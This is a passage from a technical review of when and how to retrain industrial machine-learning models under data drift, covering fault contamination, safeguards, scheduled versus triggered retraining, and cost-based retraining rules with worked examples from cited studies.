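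The test provides little evidence about outliers. The researchers tuned both methods on the same data they reported results for. Also, one of the two best settings declares drift when more than 5% of the last 10 samples are flagged. One flagged sample is already 10%, so this setting treats every outlier as drift.

Retraining would also be harder in a plant. The researchers shuffled the recordings so that the data collected after a switch included all three bearings, but a real machine has only one bearing at a time, usually a healthy one. After a change of speed, the plant could collect plenty of data on healthy bearings but none on damaged ones, and the retrained model might not recognise damage at the new speed.

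### How retraining can make a fault look normal

Suppose a bearing's vibration averages 2.0 mm/s with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the alarm limit is three standard deviations above the mean, at 2.6. The bearing wears, and its readings now average 3.0 with the same spread. An automatic system classifies this as a new operating condition, adds 100 of the new readings to 900 old ones and recalculates the limit. The mean rises to 2.1 and the standard deviation to 0.36, which puts the limit at 3.18. The old limit caught about 98% of the readings from the worn bearing, but the new one catches only 18%. The next bearing that wears out in the same way may not trigger an alarm until the damage is much worse.

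Correct labels do not fully prevent this. In VMLC, an expert labels the pictures in the buffer, so the network can learn the right answers, but the autoencoder learns from the pictures without the labels. If a loose lens fills the buffer with blurred pictures, the autoencoder learns blur as normal, and the system may stop withholding results for them.

A slow fault can have the same effect without raising an alarm. Suppose dirt in a ship motor's cooler makes the windings 0.1 °C hotter every day, and the correction is on average three days behind. After 100 days the windings are 10 °C hotter, but the corrected error is still about 0.3 °C. Tveten and Stakkeland's built-in delay protects against faults that last hours, but not against one this slow.

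Data corrupted by a faulty connection or manipulated by someone can enter the training set by the same route. Most of the safeguards are the same whatever the source.

### Safeguards

Flagged data should first go into *quarantine*, staying out of the training set until someone has found the cause. VMLC's buffer could serve this purpose if staff checked for a fault as well as labelling the pictures. Mascha suggests keeping the physical parts too, which lets staff examine a weld directly when its picture is poor.

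The reference measurements must be independent of both the model and the suspect sensor. An expert who labels a weld from a distorted picture may make the same mistake as the network. The plant needs a reading from another thermometer to check a drifting temperature sensor, and it may have to open the machine to check a suspect bearing.

A *fixed test set* shows whether a retrained model still catches known faults. It should include recordings of those faults, and the automatic system must not be able to change it. In the bearing example, testing on stored readings from the worn bearing would immediately reveal the fall from 98% to 18%. VMLC instead splits the combined old and new data into training and evaluation sets at each retraining, so contaminated pictures can enter both. Tveten and Stakkeland set their alarm limits on separate data that should contain neither faults nor drifts.

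A fixed test set also becomes outdated. If the plant permanently replaces its camera, a poor result on pictures from the old one may not matter. Someone therefore has to decide which old tests still apply and add newly labelled samples from the current process. This is one reason to require approval from a person who knows the machine before a new model goes into use. That person can also check the maintenance log for causes that aren't visible in the data.

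If the new model is wrong, the plant needs a *rollback* to the previous one. The plant has to store the old alarm limits and corrections along with the old model, because in the bearing example the limit was what had gone wrong. Rollback helps less after a real change in the machine, since the old model may also be wrong. Staff would then have to rely on manual checks until they have a better model.

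Keeping one alarm that retraining cannot alter also makes sense. On the ship motors, a fixed limit of 130 °C caught every simulated fault, whichever way the baseline had shifted. It typically gave only 15 minutes' warning before the motor failed, compared with 42 to 56 minutes for the corrected model, so it works better as a backup to the model than as a replacement for it.

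## Fixed schedules compared with triggered retraining

After ruling out a fault, plant operators still have to decide when to retrain the model. The simplest rule is a fixed schedule, such as once a month, which needs no drift detector. Retraining only after an alarm could avoid unnecessary updates in quiet periods and replace the model sooner after a change. The welding simulation could not show whether retraining after alarms is better, because it did not include a fixed schedule with the same number of updates as the alarm-based method.

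*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared scheduled and triggered retraining in 3,933 simulated runs. When the model did not change between retrainings, a schedule usually gave better accuracy than either of two triggers. However, some of this advantage came from the triggers' settings, and both triggers needed the true label of every sample immediately, which few plants can provide.

### The simulated streams

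A synthetic stream has 10,000 samples, each with ten random inputs and a yes-or-no label. A logistic regression predicts the label from a weighted sum of the inputs, and the simulator reveals the true label right after each prediction. At sample 5,000, the rule that connects the inputs to the label changes in one of three ways:

- **Abrupt drift:** a new rule replaces the old one at once.
- **Gradual drift:** the old rule turns into the new one over 1,000 samples.
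- **Recurring drift:** the two rules alternate every 1,000 samples.

The inputs keep the same distribution throughout. This is pure concept drift, and a detector that watched only the inputs would find nothing.

Dasari also used streams of 50,000 samples from two real datasets, one of harmless and malicious network traffic and the other of repaid and defaulted loans. The simulator imposed the same three drift patterns on these streams.

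Each run had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. A new model took 10, 100 or 500 samples to train and another 1, 5 or 20 to deploy, and the old model kept predicting in the meantime. No retraining could start while another was under way. Dasari compared four policies:

- **Periodic:** spread the budget evenly over the stream, which means every 500 samples with a budget of 20.
- **Error threshold:** retrain when more than 27% of the last 200 predictions were wrong.
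- **ADWIN:** retrain when the ADWIN drift detector finds a change in the error rate.
- **None:** never retrain.

### How ADWIN finds a change

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values and looks for a point in it where the average changed. Here each value is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The original version works as follows:

1. Add the newest value to the window.
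2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁, and compute the average of each. Repeat this for different splits.
3. Compare the difference between the two averages with a limit ε.
4. If the difference exceeds ε for any split, raise an alarm and drop the older part. Otherwise keep the whole window and wait for the next value.

The limit is

ε = √[½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ)]

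where n is the length of the window and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. Small samples vary more, so ε is larger when either part is short.

Dasari set δ to 0.002 and the window size to 500. With 250 values in each part, ε is √(0.004 × 13.8), or about 0.235, so the error rate has to differ between them by 23.5 percentage points. In the calibration runs, the error rate was about 24% before the drift, and a frozen model's error rate rose to about 51% after an abrupt drift. This 27-point rise is only slightly above the limit, which fits Dasari's finding that ADWIN caught abrupt drift in some random versions of the stream and missed it in others.

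### Results for frozen models

The following table shows the average accuracy after the drift on synthetic data, for models that stayed frozen between retrainings:

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| None | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

The schedule's lead over both triggers was statistically significant after abrupt and gradual drift. The order reversed under recurring drift, but the error threshold's 4.1-point lead was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.14).

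Unlucky timing may also have hurt the schedule under recurring drift. With a budget of 10, it retrains every 1,000 samples, which is also how often the rule switches. If retraining coincides with the switches, as the settings imply, each new model is trained on data from the rule that has just ended. A plant that retrains at every change of season or product could make the same mistake.

Periodic retraining also had the highest average accuracy on both real datasets. On the network data it reached 0.884 after abrupt drift, compared with 0.618 for ADWIN. On the loan data the two were nearly equal, averaging 0.704 for periodic retraining and 0.692 for ADWIN over all three drift patterns. Each real dataset provided only three versions of the stream, so these results are less certain than the synthetic ones. Few changes in a factory would be as extreme as the drift in the network data, where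 a model that never retrained was right only 29% of the time and would have done better with its answers reversed.

### Why the triggers did badly

Retraining triggered by the error threshold used most of its budget before the drift. Across the runs with frozen models, 66–77% of these retrainings came too early, compared with about half of those on the fixed schedule.

The 27% threshold explains much of this. Dasari chose it because it was clearly above the normal error rate of 23.8%, which varied by only 1.2 points between runs. But that variation is for averages over whole runs. The trigger averages 200 predictions, which gives a standard error of 3 points, so about one window in eight exceeds 27% by chance. The first 5,000 samples contain 25 separate windows, so about three false alarms are likely even without counting overlapping windows.

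At the shortest delay, the error threshold triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none after it. This equals the average of the three retraining budgets, so the policy evidently used its whole budget before the drift in every run. Its accuracy after abrupt drift was 0.493, about the same as never retraining. At the longest delay of the main experiment, it had to wait 520 samples between retrainings, and it averaged 3.7 before the drift and 4.2 after it. Its accuracy rose to 0.717, slightly better than the schedule's overall average of 0.703, and the schedule got a little worse with longer delays. The schedule was therefore more accurate than a trigger that could fire repeatedly on noise, but not more accurate than one that had to pause after each retraining, which a plant can deliberately require.

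Another remedy is to retrain only after K consecutive windows show drift, a rule of thumb from the soft-sensor paper *Slack More, Predict Better*. If Dasari's trigger had required three separate windows in a row above 27%, the chance of a false alarm would have fallen from one in eight for a single window to about one in 500 for any given three. But the alarm would then have come about 400–600 samples after an abrupt drift, while a fixed schedule with a budget of 20 retrainings would retrain every 500 samples regardless. *Slack More, Predict Better* also suggests periodic retraining, such as daily or weekly, for slow drift and triggered retraining when a monitor detects drift explicitly.

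ADWIN, by contrast, raised too few alarms, using only 30% of its budget under gradual drift. This would be expected if its window held at most 500 samples. When an error rate climbs steadily by 27 points over 1,000 samples, the older and newer parts of a 500-sample window differ by only about 7 points, wherever the window is split. Under the formula, an alarm requires a difference of at least 23.5 points. An unlimited window would still have contained the 5,000 samples from before the drift. By the end of the transition, the newest 500 errors would have averaged about 20 points more than the rest, well above a limit of about 13 points. The failure may therefore come more from the short window than from ADWIN itself.

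The soft-sensor rule has a similar weakness. As an alternative to consecutive windows, it allows retraining when performance gets more than δ% worse than a recent baseline. Suppose a model's error grows by 2% a week, the baseline is the average of the previous four weeks, and δ is 10. The current error is always about 5% above the baseline, so the rule never triggers retraining, even though the error is 2.8 times as large after a year. Comparing the current error with the error at the last validation would avoid this. The paper gives no values for K or δ and does not test the rule.

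### Update delays and lost retraining slots

A long delay can also disrupt a schedule. With a budget of 20, Dasari's schedule has a slot every 500 samples, but the slowest update in the main experiment takes 520 samples. A retraining that starts at sample 500 finishes at 1,020, so the slot at 1,000 is lost and the next retraining starts at 1,500. Every second slot is lost this way, so only ten of the 20 retrainings take place.

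If each update takes L samples and the scheduled slots are P samples apart, retraining actually happens every P × ⌈L/P⌉ samples, where ⌈L/P⌉ is L/P rounded up to a whole number. Here that is 500 × 2 = 1,000 samples. Lengthening the spacing between slots from 500 to 520 samples would allow 19 retrainings instead of ten. The plant could also start a missed retraining as soon as the previous one finishes.

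The Trikafta models' five-week update would make a monthly schedule miss some updates, because it takes longer than a month. In process plants with slow laboratories, even a daily schedule could miss some. Zong and colleagues warn that until the update is finished, the old model's biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production scheduling.

In the simulation, the lost slots did little harm. From the shortest to the longest of the three main delays, the schedule's accuracy fell by less than one point after abrupt or gradual drift and by 4.9 points under recurring drift. Only the schedule with a budget of 20 was affected, since the others leave at least 1,000 samples between slots. Longer delays hurt ADWIN more, because each blocked alarm matters when a policy raises few. At the longest of these delays, it used just 23% of its budget.

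### When labels are plentiful

In half of the comparison, Dasari let the model adjust its weights slightly after every sample. With these updates, the choice of policy made no practical difference. On synthetic data, accuracy after the drift was 0.771 or 0.772 under each of the three retraining policies and 0.774 without retraining. None of the 54 comparisons between policies met the study's standard for practical significance, which required a gap of more than two points. Even a delay of 2,050 samples made no difference, because the model had already adapted by the time its replacement was ready.

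Dasari concludes that a company should set up such updates before it improves its triggers. This makes sense only where labels arrive quickly and regulators allow a model to adapt in use. Of the industries described so far, chip manufacturing comes closest to meeting both conditions. The study also used a linear model, and a neural network might adapt less smoothly and forget what it learnt earlier.

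In *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026) tested retraining schedules on data from about 1,200 batches of a chemical product that Merck made over five years. A random forest predicts a batch's quality from laboratory data on its raw materials, so that staff can choose which lots to combine. During this period, one supplier moved production to another site, which affected about 30% of the batches. Retraining after every five batches worked best for both abrupt and gradual changes. At three or four batches a week, that is roughly every ten days.

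The plant records the quality of finished batches anyway, so obtaining labels takes little extra work. Gao and colleagues also found it better to leave the forest's settings, such as the number and depth of its trees, unchanged at each retraining, which saved a lot of computing. They compared schedules with one another and with no retraining, but not with triggers. The study therefore supports frequent retraining where labels are easy to obtain, but cannot show whether retraining only after an alarm would have worked as well with fewer updates.

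### Shifted inputs without a loss of accuracy

Dasari's two triggers watched prediction errors, while most detectors in industry watch sensor readings. The selection of datasets for the study provides some evidence about input detectors. Dasari examined five real datasets and kept only those with a learnable task, a shift over time, and a clear loss of accuracy caused by that shift. Three failed:

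- **Card fraud:** 190 of 428 inputs shifted between the first and second halves of the data, but the model did not consistently become less accurate.
- **Wind farm:** the years with enough labels were too close together to provide several independent comparisons.
- **Pump sensors:** the model was more than 99.97% accurate both before and after the drift, so no policy could improve on another.

Input alarms can be misleading, as the fraud data show. By chance, fewer than one of the 428 inputs should differ at the significance level Dasari used (p < 0.001). But with 590,000 transactions, even tiny shifts can be statistically significant, as in IBM's sales forecasts. Monitoring errors did not work either. Only 3.5% of the transactions were fraudulent, and ADWIN used up its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

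*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar result for models that give a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Three kinds of shift test raised an alarm on all eight tasks, but the strength of the shift hardly correlated (at most 0.19) with the drop in how often the sets contained the true answer. Retraining every quarter did not always fix the problem either. On one badly affected task, it raised the share of sets that contained the true answer only from 0% to 2.2%.

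Dasari's selection also favours schedules. In every stream that passed, the drift did serious damage, so retraining after it was always worthwhile. The main results measure accuracy, so a policy scores no higher for using fewer retrainings. On data like the fraud set, a schedule would have kept retraining for little benefit, and a well-set trigger might have avoided most of those retrainings. Both industrial datasets failed the selection, so the final comparison contains no factory data.

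### Triggers that watch the inputs

*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) compared retraining on a schedule with retraining set off by triggers that need no labels. The models predict hard disk failures, from readings the disks record about themselves, and failures of computing jobs at Alibaba and Google. The triggers apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to all inputs, to the inputs that matter most to the model, or to a few combined variables that keep 95% of the variance. The researchers measured accuracy and the energy used for training and drift detection.

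| Data | Schedule | Best trigger | Energy saved | Problems with other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | Monthly | Most important inputs | 6% | None in accuracy |
| Alibaba jobs | Weekly | Most important inputs | 44% | Testing all inputs found no drift, and the AUROC was at least 4% lower |
| Google jobs | Daily | All inputs | 8% | The other two raised so many alarms that they used more energy than the schedule |

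No trigger was best on every dataset. Testing all inputs worked best on the Google data but never triggered retraining on the Alibaba data, where the model needed it. The savings in the table assume that the company already knows which trigger suits its data. To find out, it needs labelled data from past drifts. Detection used less than 4% of the energy, so a plant could run several detectors alongside its existing schedule and check later which alarms came before a real loss of accuracy.

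The Dutch bank ING retrains its forecasts of server load once a month. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) compared this schedule with a trigger called FEDD on 16 series of processor and memory use. FEDD summarises a stretch of data in eight numbers, such as its variance and how strongly successive values correlate, and raises an alarm when they differ too much from those of a reference stretch. The trigger led to similar accuracy in most cases, but the monthly schedule was better where the data changed quickly.

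After each alarm, FEDD stops checking for changes until it has collected a new reference stretch. This prevents repeated alarms, but FEDD misses any further change in the meantime, which may be one reason it did worse on fast-changing data. Gaps in the recordings also caused trouble, because calculating the eight numbers requires a continuous series.

A soft sensor would probably benefit less from such a trigger, because it estimates a quantity from other measurements. ING's model predicts future server load from past load, so its inputs include true past values of the quantity it predicts. In the invented moulding plant, the pressure readings did not show the change to a lighter resin. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) also found that retraining after changes in how the inputs cluster was about as accurate as retraining at every interval, but malware has little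 in common with sensor data.

### Schedules combined with alarms

A plant can use both methods, for example by checking the model on a schedule and retraining only if the check shows a need. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) tested a yearly check of this kind on 1.35 million loans. If the inputs have shifted little, the system does nothing. After a moderate shift, it recalibrates the predicted probabilities if they have become inaccurate. After a severe shift, it retrains the model.

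Over nine years, the system retrained once and recalibrated twice. Its average AUROC was 0.641, compared with 0.661 for retraining every year and 0.608 for never retraining. It kept about three fifths of the benefit of yearly retraining with one ninth of the retrainings. This result is probably optimistic, because Rahman and Tabassum chose the limits using the same nine years.

The order of the checks is a problem for industrial use. The system checks the inputs first and ignores a fall in accuracy if the inputs have barely shifted, so it would not respond to the lighter resin even after laboratory results had revealed the error. After a severe shift, it retrains even if accuracy is still good. In a plant with some labels, a confirmed loss of accuracy should be enough to trigger a response.

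*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes a policy that comes closer to this. It retrains only if a detector has found drift, enough labels are available, and the model has become clearly worse. If there is drift but either of the other conditions fails, staff get an alert instead, which can lead to retraining if enough labels arrive while the drift alarm is still active. Staff also get an alert if accuracy has dropped somewhat without a drift alarm, and monitoring then increases for a while. This policy suits plants with slow laboratories, since an input alarm can prompt staff to take samples before anyone commits to a new model.

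*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, by Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), describes a system that combines weekly checks with triggered retraining and has run in car-parts factories since 2023. Their company, Liveline Technologies, manages more than 200 pairs of models for polymer products. One model in each pair predicts the process from readings such as barrel temperature and screw speed, and the other uses those predictions to learn how to control it. Each week, software checks all the models and retrains a model if its performance has fallen past a limit set for that factory, if the equipment has changed, or if enough new data have accumulated. The software also compares sensor readings with the training data.

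On average, each product is retrained 3.2 times a quarter, or about once every four weeks. Falling performance causes 32% of retrainings, and changes to equipment or the process cause the other 68%. None are attributed to new data alone, so this condition either rarely applies or is counted under another cause. Training each model takes one to two hours, so after a sudden change the wait for the weekly check can be much longer than the retraining.

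Only 78% of the retrained models pass a test on production runs held back from training. A new model must also outperform the old one before it goes into use, and a conventional controller takes over if no valid model is available. Dasari's simulator puts every new model into use untested, so a policy that retrains on too little data can replace a model with a worse one.

All the figures come from Liveline's own dashboards, and Gu and colleagues do not compare the system with a fixed schedule. Retraining once every four weeks would lead to about as many retrainings as the combined system, so any advantage of the combined system would have to come from better timing. Known changes to the equipment or process determine the timing of two thirds of its retrainings, and a maintenance log could identify those changes without a drift detector.

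## Weighing the cost of retraining against the cost of a stale model

Schedules and alarms can both lead a plant to retrain too often or too late. The right frequency depends on what each mistake costs, which differs greatly between a chip factory that refits a model in seconds and a drug company that needs five weeks to do so.

### What each mistake costs

| Mistake | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
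| Too often | Labels | Staff saw through welds that they could have sold |
| Too often | Validation | Engineers test the new model on hundreds of samples |
| Too often | Downtime | The line runs without a valid model, or stops |
| Too often | New errors | The new model is worse than the old one |
| Too often | Lost knowledge | A model retrained on T-joints forgets overlap joints |
| Too late | Defects | Bad parts pass, or the plant scraps good ones |
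| Too late | Recalls | Customers receive bad parts before anyone notices |
| Too late | Invalid records | An emission model produces wrong figures until the next audit |

Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015) divide the cost of an update into computing, delayed predictions, labels and communication in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*. They write that labels are often the scarcest resource in chemical plants. They also estimate that changes such as a new supplier or a replaced sensor happen about once a year, so a model that updated itself every second would make roughly 30 million updates between changes.

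One study tested different intervals for updating a model that estimates the remaining activity of a catalyst, using eight months of hourly data from a chemical reactor. Updating after every sample gave the lowest error, but updating every 54 samples, or a little over two days, gave the largest reduction in error per unit of computing.

This calculation sets the cost of labels to zero. Every interval in the test used all the labels, so including their cost would add the same amount to each. Computing would then be a smaller share of the total cost, and the best interval would move back towards updating after every sample. To save on labels, a plant therefore has to measure fewer samples, not just update less often. The best ratio is also not always the best choice. Spending $1 to save $10 has a better ratio than spending $10 to save $50, but the net gain is $9 instead of $40.

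The best policy can also depend on how heavily retraining is weighed against errors. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* counts each retraining as equivalent to some number of wrong predictions. Suppose one policy retrains 20 times and makes 1,000 errors, and another retrains 5 times and makes 1,600. The second retrains 15 fewer times but makes 600 more errors, so it is better if each retraining counts as more than 40 errors.

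The paper compared its own policy, which can also alert staff or return to the old model, with six others on 13 data streams. Frequent retraining worked best when it was cheap. When retraining cost more, the paper's policy beat all three of the main alternatives (periodic retraining, retraining after every alarm and never retraining) on only four streams, and only within a limited range of costs on each. When a retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, skipping the trial of each new model improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. Few factories have retraining costs that low. If an error costs $50 and a retraining costs $20,000, a retraining costs as much as 400 errors.

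### A threshold for the probability of a shift

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, turns the two mistakes into a rule. A company should retrain when

P(shift) > cost of needless retraining / cost of staying stale

Katz, who leads a forecasting team at Airbnb, argues for the rule but doesn't test it in an experiment. The rule follows if retraining costs the same whether or not the process has changed, and if it removes all the harm. Suppose retraining costs C, a stale model costs B after a harmful shift, and the probability of such a shift is p. Waiting then costs pB on average, so retraining is cheaper when p is above C/B.

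Suppose retraining costs $20,000 and a stale model would cost $80,000 in defects. The threshold is then 0.25. The plant's detector raises an alarm in 90% of weeks with a harmful shift and in 5% of weeks without one. If harmful shifts occur about once a year, the probability of one in any given week, before looking at the detector, is about 2%. This is the *prior*. After an alarm, Bayes' rule gives

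P(shift | alarm) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.27

This is just above the threshold, so the plant should retrain, even though the alarm is probably false. In the week after a tool change, the prior might be 30%. The same alarm then gives

P(shift | alarm) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.89

Katz recommends doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes. After the tool change, the decision stays the same, because doubling the retraining cost raises the threshold only to 0.5. In the ordinary week, the decision reverses if retraining costs $22,000 instead of $20,000, or if the false alarm rate is 6% instead of 5%, and few plants know either number that precisely.

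The simple ratio also makes retraining look better than it is when a new model comes late or solves only part of the problem. If retraining prevents 60% of the $80,000 in harm, it saves $48,000 and the threshold rises to 0.42. If the harm adds up at $1,000 a day for 80 days and an update takes five weeks, as it did for the Trikafta models, retraining can save only the last $45,000, and the threshold is 0.44.

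Risks with the same average cost can be very different. A 4% chance of a $2 million recall also costs $80,000 on average, but a small company might not survive the recall and could reasonably choose a lower threshold.

### Maintenance records as prior evidence

Katz suggests raising the prior around known events, such as product launches and price changes, and demanding stronger evidence in quiet periods. In a factory, the maintenance log can identify such events. If laboratory results showed that the model had gone wrong after three of the last ten tool changes, the prior after the next one is about 30%. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. But even with a prior of 7%, the probability of a harmful shift after an alarm is 0.58, well above the threshold.

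However, the detector's false alarm rate may not stay at 5%. A tool change often shifts the readings without harming the predictions, and an alarm raised by such a change counts as false here. If the detector raised an alarm after half of the harmless tool changes, the probability that an alarm is correct would fall from 0.89 to 0.44. The plant should therefore estimate false alarm rates separately for ordinary weeks and for weeks after maintenance.

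The prior also affects how much the detector is worth. Without a detector, the plant would leave the model alone in an ordinary week, because 2% is below the threshold, and retrain after every tool change, because 30% is above it. With the detector, it would retrain only after an alarm. The average costs, with the 5% false alarm rate in both cases, are:

| | Without a detector | With a detector |
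|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | $1,600 | $1,500 |
| Week after a tool change | $20,000 | $8,500 |

With these invented numbers, the detector saves $100 in an ordinary week and $11,500 after a tool change, mostly by showing when retraining is unnecessary. If it raised false alarms after half of the harmless changes, it would still save $5,200. This suggests that a detector can be useful even when the log records the date of a change.

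### Measuring a few samples before deciding

When the probability is close to the threshold, a plant can often improve the decision by testing some samples first. Suppose $1,000 of laboratory tests would determine whether the model is wrong. After an alarm in an ordinary week, retraining immediately costs $20,000. Testing first and retraining only if the model is wrong costs $1,000 plus 27% of $20,000, or about $6,400 on average.

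Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, describe a system that works this way. It estimates the probability of each type of drift from unlabelled data and requests more labels when drift seems likely. From these labels it calculates an upper bound on the current error rate:

upper bound = error rate in the labelled samples + margin for uncertainty

If the bound is below the plant's limit, the system keeps predicting and makes at most low-effort corrections. Otherwise, it stops relying on the model and prepares to retrain or return to an earlier version. It also limits the total number of labels and enforces a minimum wait between retrainings.

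The bound is valid only if the system picks samples at random from recent production, so it can't be used with the melamine plant's method of choosing unusual spectra. Random sampling can also require many labels. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, a plant needs at least 59 samples with no errors, and a bound that stays valid through repeated checks needs more. Few welding shops would label 59 samples, because each label requires sawing up a part.

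The system missed almost no periods of excessive error in tests on two image collections and a synthetic stream. It learns to recognise types of drift from artificial examples, which may not resemble the drift caused by a worn check ring or a new lamp.

As a different check, Katz suggests fitting a small model to recent labelled data and comparing it with the one in use. If both do badly, the problem may be in the inputs or labels. If the small model does much better, the process has probably changed. But a faulty sensor could give the same result, so plant staff still have to rule that out separately.

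### CARA and the cost of staleness

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents CARA, a method that estimates the cost of a stale model from the samples the model currently has to predict. CARA weights the model's errors on recent labelled samples by how closely those samples resemble the current inputs. If a plant is making only product A this month, errors on product B hardly count. CARA then subtracts the same estimate calculated from the model's original training data, which leaves the part of the cost due to changes in the data.

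The user must express the cost of retraining in the same units as the cost of staleness. If training takes five seconds and the user would accept 30 errors to save one second, the cost of retraining is 150 errors. CARA replays past data to find the settings with the lowest total cost. One version retrains when the staleness cost passes a threshold, another when the total staleness cost since the last retraining passes a threshold, and a third at fixed intervals.

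On electricity prices, CARA's threshold version retrained 2.4 times on average and was 68% accurate, while ADWIN retrained 20 times and was 72% accurate. On a forest-cover dataset, the threshold version retrained 17 times and was 66% accurate, while ADWIN retrained 43 times and was 80% accurate. These averages, taken over a wide range of retraining costs, do not support the paper's claim that CARA is more accurate with fewer retrainings. CARA was more accurate when the retraining cost was low, but it also retrained often in those cases.

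CARA came much closer to the lowest possible total cost, exceeding it by 8% on the electricity data, compared with 286% for ADWIN. But these totals use CARA's own estimate of staleness, so the test measures the quantity that CARA minimises. The comparison also favours CARA because ADWIN cannot take the cost of retraining into account.

### Forecasting the total cost

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, try to predict how accurate the current model and its possible replacements will be. They divide the future into T periods and calculate

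total cost = eN × (α × number of retrainings + err₁ + err₂ + … + err_T)

Here e is the cost of one wrong prediction, N is the number of predictions per period, and err₁ to err_T are the error rates in each period. The ratio α is c/(eN), where c is the cost of retraining once. If retraining costs $20,000, an error costs $50 and the plant makes 1,000 predictions per period, α is 0.4. A new model that lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points then pays for itself after four periods.

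Their method, the *Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster* (UPF), works as follows:

1. It collects the error rates of past models on later data. The experiments used 21 such values from seven past periods.
2. A linear regression learns to predict an error rate from the period in which a model was trained, the period in which it is used, its age, and how far the average inputs moved between the two latest datasets.
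3. The method turns each prediction into a range of possible error rates with probabilities.
4. It adds up the possible future costs of retraining now and of keeping the current model.
5. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the total cost is lower with retraining.

The plant would exceed the 95th percentile cost only one time in twenty. If keeping the model has a typical cost of 1.9 and a 95th percentile of 2.8, while retraining has a typical cost of 2.0 and a 95th percentile of 2.3, the method retrains. Such cases should be rare, because the method assumes the same variance for every forecast, which gives both totals about the same spread. Using the 95th percentile instead of the median lowered the cost by 0.3–4.2% on five of six datasets and raised it slightly on the electricity data.

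### A limit on the number of retrainings

Regol and colleagues also give a formula for the largest number of retrainings, r*, that can be optimal:

r* ≤ T − √(α/L)

L is the largest difference in error rate between two models trained one period apart, when both predict the same data. With eight periods, an L of 0.02 and an α of 0.9, α/L is 45 and its square root is 6.7. The limit is 1.3, which allows at most one retraining.

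Direct calculation shows that no retraining schedule can save more than it costs. A model retrained in period t is at most 0.02 × t better than the original and is used for 9 − t periods. A single retraining therefore saves at most 0.02 × 4 × 5, or 0.4, when the plant retrains in period 4 or 5, which is less than the retraining cost of 0.9. Even a free new model in every period would save at most 0.02 × (1 + 2 + … + 8), or 0.72, which is still less than the cost of one retraining.

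The printed formula can also set the limit one retraining too low. With a single period, an L of 0.5 and an α of 0.3, the limit is 0.2, which rules out retraining. But if the new model lowers the error rate by 0.5, retraining saves more than it costs. The proof correctly limits the gain from one more retraining, but the count that follows seems to be off by one.

A plant has to estimate L from its history, which is risky. If the error rates of successive models have never differed by more than 2 percentage points, retraining will not be worthwhile according to the formula, but after a change in raw material, a retrained model could have an error rate 20 points lower than the old one's.

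### Results on seven datasets

The researchers compared total costs over a range of α values. The *oracle* is the retraining schedule someone would choose to minimize total cost if they already knew all future error rates.

| Data | UPF | Best alternative | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.578 | 2.715 (CARA) | 2.422 |
| Flight delays | 2.287 | 2.275 (CARA) | 2.230 |
| Fake reviews | 0.1293 | 0.1294 (CARA) | 0.1275 |
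| Game reviews | 0.319 | 0.320 (CARA) | 0.317 |
| Wildlife photos | 3.050 | 3.737 (ADWIN) | 2.497 |
| Synthetic, covariate shift | 0.383 | 0.384 (CARA) | 0.372 |
| Synthetic, concept drift | 0.067 | 0.073 (CARA) | 0.063 |

UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. On flight delays, CARA's cost was about 0.5% lower. UPF's lead was clear on wildlife photos, electricity prices and the synthetic concept drift, but at most 0.4% on the other three datasets where it led. The researchers changed CARA slightly for this comparison by leaving out the subtraction that isolates the effect of changed data.

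For electricity prices, they report more detail at a low and a high retraining cost:

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Accuracy | Cost | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN (more sensitive setting) | 1.2 | 72% | 2.39 | 1.2 | 72% | 3.32 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 | 0 | 65% | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| Oracle | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 66% | 2.68 |

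ADWIN retrained equally often in both cases because it doesn't take costs into account. (In Dasari's simulation, it also missed many drifts.) UPF did take the retraining cost into account, but when that cost was low, it retrained less than half as often as the oracle. It closed only about a third of the gap between ADWIN's cost and the lowest possible cost.

At the high retraining cost, UPF appears to beat CARA by 0.09. But CARA and the oracle differ by 0.10, even though neither ever retrained and their costs should therefore be the same. That difference probably comes from using different samples of the data, so UPF's lead at this retraining cost could also be chance.

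On game reviews, when the cost of retraining was low, UPF retrained about as often as the oracle but at the wrong times, and it did worse than methods that retrained more often.

### Using the forecast in a factory

None of the seven datasets is a stream of industrial sensor readings. UPF needs labelled data from every period, even when the model is not retrained, and the cost formula omits the cost of these labels. Labels are free for electricity prices and flight delays, but in a welding shop they could cost more than retraining, and UPF would then lose much of its advantage.

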